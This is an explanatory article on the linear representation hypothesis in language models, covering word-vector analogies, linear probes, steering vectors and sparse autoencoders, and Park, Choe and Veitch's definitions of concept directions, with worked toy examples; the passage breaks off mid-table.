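# The linear representation hypothesis and the causal inner product

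## What does it mean to say that a concept is a direction?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and compute with them. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept that a reader would recognise in the text, such as the gender of the person it describes, corresponds to one direction in the space of these vectors. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give two more examples in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*: whether a text is in French or English, and whether it is in the present or past tense.

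A researcher who knows a concept's direction could measure the concept in a model's internal vector with one dot product, and could change it by adding a vector. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the hope that a catalogue of interpretable vectors would let people understand networks and even control them. The paper also cautions that neural networks, like most computer programs, may rely on data structures far more intricate than a collection of separate items.

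### From a text to the next word

A language model computes the probability of each possible next word in a text. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network with a stack of layers. Given the text "He is the", the model splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. These vectors are the initial values of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Each layer computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back. Part of this computation carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so by the last layer the vector at "the" can reflect that the sentence began with "He".

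To predict the next word, the model uses only the final-layer vector at the last position. This is the context vector, λ(x), where x stands for the text so far. Park and colleagues call it the "embedding", which invites confusion, because many others keep that word for the starting vectors in the table. For each possible next word y the model also stores an unembedding vector, γ(y). It multiplies λ(x) and γ(y) number by number and adds up the products. The total is the dot product of the two vectors, and it serves as the word's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

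P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′)), where the sum runs over all words y′ in the vocabulary.

An invented model with two numbers per vector and four words is enough to show the arithmetic, though real models use vectors of thousands of numbers and vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens or more. The four words are "king", "queen" and their French counterparts "roi" and "reine", and the context vector is (−1, 0).

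| Next word | Unembedding vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | −1 | 77.6% |
| queen | (3, 1) | −3 | 10.5% |
| roi | (3, 3) | −3 | 10.5% |
| reine | (5, 3) | −5 | 1.4% |

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. The logit of "queen" is 2 below that of "king", so "king" is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as "queen".

### Directions, angles and whitening

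Subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" gives (2, 0), and subtracting "roi" from "reine" gives the same result. In this small model, the step from male to female is therefore the same in both languages. A direction is such a step without its length, so (1, 0), (2, 0) and (10, 0) all have the same direction, and (−2, 0) has the opposite one. The step from English to French is (2, 2) for both the male and the female words.

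A concept's direction can involve several coordinates of a network's internal vector. Each coordinate belongs to one unit, or neuron, so a concept would have a neuron of its own only if its direction ran along a coordinate axis. In practice, the vectors for features do not seem to line up with individual neurons, as Bau Lab's course notes, *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, point out.

Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 for vectors that point in opposite ways. The gender step (2, 0) and the language step (2, 2) have a dot product of 4 and a cosine of about 0.71, so the angle between them is 45 degrees.

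The dot product is one example of an inner product, which is a rule that assigns a number to each pair of vectors. The number does not depend on the order of the vectors, is linear in each of them, and is positive when a non-zero vector is paired with itself. In coordinates, an inner product has the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix. The dot product is the case in which M is the identity matrix. The choice of M determines the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. The "causal inner product" of Park and colleagues uses one such choice of M.

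Their choice is based on covariance. The covariance of two coordinates, over a set of vectors, is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it is positive when the coordinates tend to rise together. The covariance of a coordinate with itself is its variance. In the four-word model, the first coordinate has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Whitening is a linear change of coordinates after which every coordinate has variance 1 and every pair of coordinates has covariance 0. Here, subtracting the second coordinate from the first is enough. The words move to (0, 1), (2, 1), (0, 3) and (2, 3), the corners of a square. The gender step is still (2, 0), but the language step is now (0, 2), so the angle between them has increased from 45 to 90 degrees.

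### Where the idea came from

The idea goes back to word vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues gave the best-known example in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). If you subtract the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and add the vector for "Woman", the nearest word vector is that of "Queen". They called the finding somewhat surprising and designed new models to preserve such regularities. A companion paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), reports that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lands nearest to "Paris". The model behind that result was trained only to make each word's vector useful for predicting nearby words.

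In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) designed a training objective to make the difference between two word vectors encode how much more likely other words are to occur near one of the two words than near the other. In their corpus, a word near "ice" was 8.9 times as likely to be "solid" as a word near "steam" was. The ratio was 0.085 for "gas" and 1.36 for "water", which is related to both. The difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" was meant to encode these ratios. Their best vectors, trained on 42 billion tokens, correctly answered 75.0% of 19,544 analogy questions such as "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to what?".

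That score did not carry over to a broader test. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 99,200 questions on 40 relations. They trained GloVe vectors on their own corpus, and the same vectors scored 80.4% on the older set and 28.5% on BATS. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller drop, from 75% to under 30%, but it compares scores from two different sets of vectors.

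Much of the gap comes from the choice of questions. More than half of the semantic questions in the older test covered a single easy relation, between countries and their capitals. When Gladkova and colleagues tested vectors made from plain co-occurrence counts, the vectors scored 79% on capitals and 71% on regular plurals at their best settings, but only 25% on male–female pairs such as "actor" and "actress", and zero on animals and their shelters. They note that a low score may mean either that the vectors don't encode the relation or that they encode it in a form that a common offset cannot recover.

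High scores also need careful interpretation, because the scorer by convention bars the three words in the question from being the answer. When Linzen (2016) lifted this ban in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was the third question word in 93% of cases, so "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" would usually give "King". He also tried methods that ignore the offset. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of the third word was right 70% of the time, and even a step in the opposite direction was right 45% of the time, because a noun and its plural lie close together. The offset method still beat these baselines in every category, averaging 60% on one set of vectors against 24% for the nearest neighbour. Word vectors therefore do contain some consistent directions, but fewer and rougher ones than the king and queen example suggests.

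### All features, or some?

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread much later. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used it in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They trace the rise to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022), a paper led from the AI company Anthropic. It stated that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, which is the space of a network's internal vectors. "Feature" has no agreed definition, but in most of this literature it means roughly what "concept" means here, a property of the input that a researcher tries to measure or change.

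The claim that a concept is a direction leaves open how many features it covers. In a 2024 post, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith distinguished a weak form of the claim, that some or many features are directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all are. He considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because even a long list of confirmed directions is little evidence about the features that nobody has checked.

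Clear exceptions count against the strong form, and researchers have reported several, among them the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, because whenever a feature turns out not to be a direction, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name the model, the place inside the model, the feature and the data. They use gender to show that studies can give different features the same label. Park and colleagues studied whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", while Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied gender bias in sentences that begin "I asked the nurse a question", so a result about one does not by itself establish a result about the other.

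### Three meanings of "linear"

The word "linear" is also ambiguous. Victor Veitch, a co-author of the 2023 paper, described the hypothesis as widely believed folk wisdom in his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* (Veitch, 2023). He had set out to learn whether it was true, but "quickly abandoned" that question and asked what the claim means instead. He and his co-authors found three meanings in use.

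In the sense used in word analogies, a concept is linear if the differences between the vectors for paired words ("woman" minus "man", "queen" minus "king") all lie along one line through the origin (a one-dimensional subspace).

Another meaning is that a linear probe can read the concept's value from a model's internal vectors. A linear probe is a linear function that a researcher fits to those vectors. To build one that distinguishes French from English, the researcher runs the model on many texts in both languages, records the internal vector h for each, and looks for weights w and a constant b such that w · h + b is positive for French and negative for English. If the function also sorts new texts correctly, the concept is linear in this sense. Alain and Bengio applied such classifiers to image models in 2016 and found that the deeper the layer, the better a linear function could pick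 out features such as the presence of a cat or a dog. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) cites this as an early result in the line of work that led to the hypothesis.

High probe accuracy can mislead in two ways. First, if the French texts in the sample are mostly about men, the fitted weights may pick up gender along with language, as Park and colleagues point out. Second, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to produce its output. Lee and colleagues think much of the literature has conflated the two. Garg and colleagues also distinguish storing features linearly from being able to read them linearly. A network could add many feature vectors together so that only a non-linear procedure can recover the individual features from the sum.

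The remaining meaning concerns intervention. Researchers can change a model's output by adding a vector, called a steering vector, to one of the model's internal vectors while it runs. In this sense, a concept is linear if some steering vector changes it without changing other concepts. Any other change in the output is an off-target change.

The vector to add need not be the difference between "queen" and "king", as the four-word model shows. The table gives the next-word probabilities for the original context vector and for two attempts to make the next word female.

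| Added vector | New context vector | king | queen | roi | reine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (−1, 0) | 77.6% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.4% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 77.6% |
| (2, −2) | (1, −2) | 10.5% | 77.6% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Adding (2, 0), the gender step, makes the output female but also makes it French. Adding (2, −2) changes only the gender, and the combined probability of the two English words is 88.1% both before and after. This works because (2, −2) has a dot product of zero with the language step (2, 2), so adding it doesn't change the difference between the logits of "king" and "roi". The direction for measuring gender in this model is still (2, 0), because its dot product with any context vector equals the logit of "queen" minus the logit of "king".

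## What shows that directions exist inside language models?

Most of the evidence comes from the residual stream in a model's intermediate layers, well before the context vector. Researchers fit linear probes to the vectors at one layer and token position to find a direction, then change the vectors along it to see whether the output changes. The studies that made the case for directions appeared in 2022 and 2023 and used models that are now small or out of date. In 2025 and 2026, researchers studied some newer models and paid more attention to the cases that fail.

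### What linear probes can read

An early test used a model of Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing a row of them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to extend lists of moves with legal ones. Its training data contained only moves, not the rules or the board. A non-linear probe (a small neural network) could still recover the position of the discs from the model's internal vectors. Linear probes did poorly, so the board looked like an exception to the linear representation hypothesis.

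Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same eight-layer model with different labels. Earlier probes had classified each square as black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues instead used "mine", "yours" or empty, from the current player's point of view, and tested their probes on 1,000 games held out from training.

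| Method | Lowest accuracy across layers | Highest accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained model | 33.9% | 37.0% |
| Guessing each square's most common state, without a probe | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, black or white | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe, black or white | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine or yours | 90.9% | 99.6% |

On black's turns "mine" means black, and on white's turns it means white. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other, but a linear function cannot, because a linear probe for black has fixed weights and would have to reverse them whenever the turn changed.

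A failed linear probe is evidence against only one description of a feature, and a probe for another description may still succeed. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a researcher can keep relabelling the feature until a linear probe works. Nanda and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with Newton's law of gravity, which contains the square of the distance between two objects. If a neuron in a physics model tracked the squared distance, they noted, whether the model represented distance linearly would be a matter of viewpoint.

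In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) probed ordinary language models for continuous quantities. They fed the names of places, historical figures and artworks, along with news headlines, to Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and to smaller Pythia models. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name or headline and used it to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

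The linear probes' accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. At 60% of the depth of the largest Llama-2 model, R² on unseen names was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books, and 0.84 for the year in which a historical figure died. It was only 0.36 for locations within New York City, most of which are obscure. Non-linear probes with 256 neurons improved R² by at most 0.02 across the Llama-2 models, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as strong evidence that the information is represented linearly.

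Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether the map could come from the probe's training rather than from the model. A model might store only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could then learn each country's latitude from its training labels and produce a passable map that the model did not contain. So they withheld whole countries from the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong absolute position. They called this weak evidence for a real internal map. When they withheld whole decades of songs, films and books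 from the probes for dates, the error rose less, from 0.105 to 0.122.

Even very high R² scores for date probes are compatible with time lying along either a straight line or a curve. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) re-analysed part of the same data at layer 16 of the 7-billion-parameter model and fitted a curve through several dimensions to the release dates of 29,503 works. A linear function can still recover the year from points on such a curve.

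A probe for an abstract concept may also pick up something that is only correlated with the concept. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how the three sizes of Llama-2 represent the truth of simple statements about which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger and what a Spanish word means. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they read the vector at layer 15, above the punctuation mark that ends the statement. True sentences are often likely, so a probe for truth might only detect likely text. Negated sentences help distinguish truth from likelihood because they can be likely but false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country.

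As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. These probes did worse than chance on some of the datasets in which likely statements tend to be false. Probes trained to detect truth generalized much better to new datasets. In the two larger models, truth probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words.

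The truth direction is more general in some of the three models than in others. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the step from false to true pointed in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter model it pointed the same way for both. Marks and Tegmark also concede that, with statements this simple, they cannot tell whether the direction represents "true" or "commonly believed".

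In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) reproduced a linear separation of true and false statements in a one-layer transformer. The model first memorised individual facts and learned to separate true from false much later in training. Experiments on pretrained language models supported this account.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

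Suppose the four-word model from the previous section had a third number in its context vector, 1 for texts in the past tense and −1 for texts in the present, and suppose every unembedding vector had a zero as its third number. A probe could predict the tense perfectly from the context vector's third number, but that number would add nothing to any logit, so changing it would not change any probability. The same can happen in an intermediate layer if no later layer responds to the direction.

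*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer Othello model played legal moves about 95% of the time, and that linear probes could read the board from it. Interventions showed that the model's choice of move did not depend on that information, although a four-layer model did use it.

The eight-layer model also changed its predicted moves when Nanda and colleagues edited its residual stream. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the probe's "mine" vector for that square at each layer. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of errors was 2.72 without the intervention and 0.10 with it. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" vector reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. These results answer the worry about relabelling, because "mine"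 and "yours" also predict how the model's moves change.

The board explains only part of the model's play. Towards the end of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the model can also find moves without first computing the whole board.

Two probes can be about equally accurate and have very different effects when a researcher adds their directions to the model's vectors. Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, with the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements. They showed the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third without a label, and shifted the vectors at the end of the third along each direction. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled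 true ones, or labelled true statements FALSE as confidently as it labelled false ones. All the test statements were about Spanish words.

| Data used to find the direction | Method | 13B model, false to true | 13B model, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B model, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities and countries | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
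| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Marks and Tegmark attribute the gap in the smaller model to overlap between features. If the truth direction is not at right angles to the direction of another feature that varies in the data, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel that feature. This helps the probe classify statements but moves it off the truth direction. Similarly, in the four-word model, the direction for measuring gender was (2, 0), while the direction for changing it was (2, −2). To classify held-out statements from the dataset used to find the direction, Marks and Tegmark multiplied the difference of averages by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, a correction closely related to whitening. They used the uncorrected difference on all other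 datasets.

An intervention can show that a direction affects a model's output without showing what the direction represents. In the bottom row of the table, a direction derived from likely and unlikely text had a large effect in the 13-billion-parameter model, even though it classified true and false statements badly. Marks and Tegmark suspect that this is because truth and likelihood are so closely correlated (0.95) among the Spanish test statements.

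Removing a direction tests whether the model's ordinary output depends on it, which adding the direction does not test. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ran this test for positive and negative sentiment in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. They used five methods to find the direction from template sentences about films. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between the five resulting directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, and none had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction.

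Tigges and colleagues then selected real film reviews that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model classified correctly, and deleted the component of its activations along the sentiment direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Deleting random directions changed it by less than 1%. When they deleted the sentiment component only at the commas, accuracy still fell to 82%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have stored information there about the sentiment of the surrounding words.

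In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also gave positive reviews the component of negative reviews along each of the five directions, and vice versa. This reversed the model's prediction in 53.5% of cases for the best direction, compared with 0.6% for a random one. The best direction came from a procedure that searches for the largest effect on the output, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit. The simple difference of averages reversed only 17.4%. These two directions had reversed 100% and 82% on the template sentences, so the effect was much weaker on ordinary prose.

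There is less causal evidence for dates. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. They found one in layer 19 of the smallest Llama-2 model whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. Fixing its activity at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Three prompts are enough to show that the neuron can affect the model's predictions, but too few to show how often it does.

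### Learned dictionaries of directions

All these experiments start from a concept that a researcher has chosen and labelled. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that looks for directions without labels. Its encoder turns an internal vector h into a long list of numbers f₁, f₂, …, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder stores one direction dᵢ for each entry in the list and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

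h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector.

Researchers train the network to rebuild h accurately from few non-zero entries. They then read the texts on which a given entry is large and try to name what those texts have in common.

Lee and colleagues describe two results. Huben and colleagues (2024) found readable features in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, including one for words that begin with "w". Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial chatbot model, and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code, flattery and deception. When they increased the bridge feature's activity, the model began to write about the bridge.

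The lists of features are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they look. A sparse autoencoder can only build vectors out of directions, so it will return directions even where the model has a curved structure, perhaps by covering the curve with several entries. Lee and colleagues therefore count much of the research with sparse autoencoders as assuming the hypothesis. The intervention on the bridge feature is better evidence, because it could have failed to change the text. The feature also shows a limit of definitions based on counterfactual pairs, since the Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious counterpart, whereas "king" has "queen".

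### When an added vector works and when it fails

Vector addition also works in some newer models for a feature that few people would think to label. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models short lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." He recorded how the residual stream at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from what Alice eats to what Bob eats, and averaged this change over many lists. He then added the average to the residual stream when the model was asked about the first fact in a new list, with different names and foods. If the vector represents "the second fact", the model should answer with what the second person in the new list eats.

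With four facts per list and 12,288 cases per model, adding the vector produced the intended answer in 84.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma 3 4B and 36.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. Random vectors of the same length did so in at most 0.01% of cases. The vector follows the order of the facts, not the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the model's state after a question about that person was closer to the pattern for the second fact than to the pattern for the third. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, this is not the description a human reader would try first.

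The differences between models are large, even though the intervention can work in all of them. When Zhou replaced the average vector with the exact change for each list, all three models gave the intended answer in more than 91% of cases. So in Llama 3.1, one shared vector is a poor substitute for the change specific to each list.

The same problem affects attempts to steer a chatbot's behaviour. A common method takes pairs of answers, one that displays a behaviour and one that does not, and averages the differences between their internal vectors to get a steering vector. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that such vectors worked for some behaviours and failed for others, and that a vector that worked on average could have the opposite effect on some inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the reason using the chat version of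 Llama-2 7B and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

Two geometric measurements predicted which behaviours he could steer reliably. The first was how closely the differences in the training pairs agreed in direction. If two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), whose cosine with each is 0.95. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), whose cosine with each is only 0.32, so it describes neither pair well. The second measurement was how cleanly the vectors for the two kinds of answer separated along the steering direction. Steering was less reliable where the two groups overlapped.

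Both measurements use only the training data, so a researcher can use them to spot likely failures before steering. Braun concludes that steering fails where a single direction is too simple an approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. His results fit that explanation, but they are correlations across datasets. Pairs could also give different directions because the questions in a set don't all test the same behaviour, which would be a problem with the dataset's label rather than with the model's representation.

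He also built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in noticeably different directions, but they performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Successful steering therefore doesn't prove that a researcher has found the one direction that represents a behaviour.

### Middle layers and the last layer

The formal theory of Park and colleagues concerns the context vector, and they tested it at the last layer. Adding a vector δ there changes the difference between the logits of any two words y and y′ by exactly δ · (γ(y) − γ(y′)), whatever the text. A vector added in a middle layer passes through the remaining layers, which are nonlinear and can carry its effect to other positions in the text. Its effect on the output can therefore vary with the input, and the formula does not predict it.

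Experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Tigges and colleagues got the best transfer from template sentences to real reviews near the middle of the model, and they speculate that models form abstract concepts there. Zhou found that his vector worked in the late-middle layers. A survey by Lee and colleagues describes two studies from 2025. One found that probing and steering for political perspective were most effective in middle layers. The other covered hallucination, refusal, flattery and several other behaviours, and found that both methods worked best at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model. Most of the non-linear features in the survey, by contrast, come from studies of the last layer.

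The experiments and the theory also concern different positions in the text. The theory describes the vector at the final position, from which the model predicts the next word. Marks and Tegmark found information about a statement's truth at the punctuation that ends it, and Tigges and colleagues found much of the information about sentiment at commas. Later layers still had to carry that information to the position where the model gives its answer.

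A proof about the last layer and a successful probe of a middle layer are not evidence for each other. Lee and colleagues cite one explanation, by Skean and colleagues (2025), of why middle layers often provide better representations in general. They list why those representations should also be more linear as an open problem.

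## How did Park, Choe and Veitch define a linear representation?

For the last layer, Park and colleagues defined one direction for a concept among the unembedding vectors and another among the context vectors. They then proved that a context vector's dot product with the first direction measures the concept, and that adding the second direction to the context vector changes the concept. Both proofs are short and need little beyond these definitions and the softmax formula.

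### Concepts as causes of the next word

Park, Choe and Veitch define a concept as anything about the output, such as its language, that could change while everything else stayed the same. They treat a concept W as a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes directly. The text so far, X, influences W, and W influences the next word, Y. Their poster, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, shows this in a diagram where the text "He is the" affects gender and language, which then affect the choice between "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

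The set-up comes from *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023), a paper Veitch co-authored on image generators. It uses a latent variable to represent everything in an image that matters to a person writing its caption. A concept can then be whether the image shows a man, but not whether its 14th pixel is red.

To keep the theory simple, Park and colleagues allow each concept W only two values, 0 and 1, and put them in order. For male⇒female, W = 0 means male and W = 1 means female. The order gives the direction a sign, so female⇒male has the opposite direction. They also assume that the output word determines the value, so W = 0 if the model produces "king". A list of counterfactual pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", is then enough to specify a concept. They write Y(0) and Y(1) for the two words in a pair.

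With a second concept Z, here English⇒French, each word has a value for each concept, and Y(w, z) is the word with W = w and Z = z.

| | English (Z = 0) | French (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Male (W = 0) | king | roi |
| Female (W = 1) | queen | reine |

Two concepts are causally separable if every cell of such a table has a well-defined entry. Gender and language are causally separable, but English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because Y(1, 1) would have to be French and Russian at once. Two grammatical concepts can be inseparable for the same reason. For example, "add" has the forms "adds" and "adding", but no form that combines the two.

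Wang and colleagues had used a stricter condition, which required the image to split into a part that depends only on one concept, a part that depends only on the other, and a remainder. Species (deer or human) and sex don't meet this condition, because male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of the image shows sex independently of species. Their editing method failed on this example, as they expected. But the words "man", "woman", "stag" and "doe" cover all four combinations, so the two concepts seem to satisfy Park, Choe and Veitch's later definition.

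*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) words the condition differently again, calling two concepts separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. This definition concerns whether one concept influences the other, whereas the table tests only whether the combinations exist. A model could have all four words in its vocabulary and still tend to switch to French whenever an intervention made its output female.

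### The direction among output words

The unembedding-side direction of W is a vector γ̄(W) such that, for every counterfactual pair,

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ̄(W), with α > 0.

The number α can differ from pair to pair, so the step from "king" to "queen" may be longer than the step from "man" to "woman", but it must point the same way. If such a vector exists, it is unique except for its length. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) also defines a stricter property, which requires the step to have the same length as well as the same direction for every pair.

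The measurement theorem follows almost at once. For any context vector λ,

log [P(Y(1) | λ) / P(Y(0) | λ)] = α λ · γ̄(W).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of Y(1) against Y(0), that is, the logarithm of how many times as likely Y(1) is. To prove the theorem, write out both probabilities with the softmax formula. Both have the same sum over the vocabulary in the denominator, so it cancels and leaves exp(λ · γ(Y(1))) / exp(λ · γ(Y(0))). The logarithm of this ratio is λ · (γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))). By the definition of γ̄(W), the difference in brackets is α γ̄(W), which completes the proof. (In their explanation of the theorem, Park and colleagues refer to the probability of "king". With the order male⇒female, the formula gives the log-odds of "queen".)

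The four-word model from the first section illustrates this, with "king" now at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1). Placing "king" at zero is arbitrary, because adding the same vector to every word would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The step from male to female is (2, 0) in both languages, and the step from English to French is (1, 1) for both genders. So γ̄ is (2, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language, and α is 1 for every pair.

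The context vector (−1, −1) has a dot product of −2 with both steps, so "queen" and "roi" are each e⁻² (about 0.14) times as likely as "king".

### How this differs from a fitted probe

The choice of texts can bias a fitted probe but not the unembedding-side direction, which depends only on word vectors. Suppose a researcher fits a probe for language to a sample in which every French text leads to a male word and every English text to a female one. In the four-word model, let the French texts have the context vector (−1, 3) and the English texts (1, −3). The French vector minus the English vector is (−2, 6), and a probe that separates the two groups as widely as possible will point in that direction.

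This vector equals six times the language direction minus four times the gender direction, so femaleness pushes the probe towards classifying a text as English. For a text with the context vector (2, −1), the model strongly favours female words and slightly favours French ones. The context vector's dot product with the language direction is 1, so the model gives "roi" a higher probability than "king" and "reine" a higher probability than "queen". But its dot product with the probe is −10, so the probe classifies the text as English.

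*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) traces correlations of this kind to a common cause, the preceding text. That text determines both the part of the internal vector that carries the concept and the part that carries everything else, so the two parts are not statistically independent. The paper therefore calculates with an artificial distribution in which they are independent, even though that distribution includes combinations that no real text would produce.

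Park and colleagues suggest that their direction might be an ideal probe, because it leaves out correlated concepts. It is ideal only for predicting the choice between two possible next words. After "She bowed to the", a model may well prefer "king" to "queen". The dot product with the gender direction would then be negative, although the text is about a woman. A researcher who wants to know whom the text describes needs a different measurement, usually a probe fitted to labelled texts.

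Lee and colleagues point out that the formalism does not cover such probes, because the theorem fixes the weights in advance and has no threshold to fit. A successful probe also does not establish that a concept has a direction in Park and colleagues' sense. *Do vision models know that three is three?* notes that a linear function can separate two classes even if the concept has no consistent direction that would be useful for changing it.

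### The direction among contexts

To define the context-side direction, Park and colleagues again compare pairs, but now they are pairs of context vectors, λ₀ and λ₁. One of their examples is "He is the monarch of England, " and "She is the monarch of England, ". The pair must meet two conditions:

- λ₁ gives W = 1 a higher probability than λ₀ does.
- For every concept Z that is causally separable from W, P(W, Z | λ₁) / P(W, Z | λ₀) = P(W | λ₁) / P(W | λ₀).

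The equation is equivalent to P(Z | W, λ₁) = P(Z | W, λ₀). This means the share of French among the female words must be the same for both contexts, and so must the share of French among the male words. If λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of the same vector λ̄(W) for every pair of contexts that meets both conditions, then λ̄(W) is the context-side direction of W.

The conditions concern the model's predictions, so replacing "He" with "She" is a sensible way to look for a pair, but the two texts qualify only if the model's predictions about every separable concept stay in proportion. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a simpler version, in which each context has a list of binary concept values and the two contexts in a pair differ in one value. It also calls a concept's representation "matched" if the same unit vector represents the concept for both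 words and contexts.

Gender is not matched in the four-word model. The table compares the original context vector with two others that favour female words.

| Context vector | Added to (−1, −1) | king | queen | roi | reine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | nothing | 77.6% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 6.0% | 44.0% | 6.0% | 44.0% |
| (1, −3) | (2, −2) | 10.5% | 77.6% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

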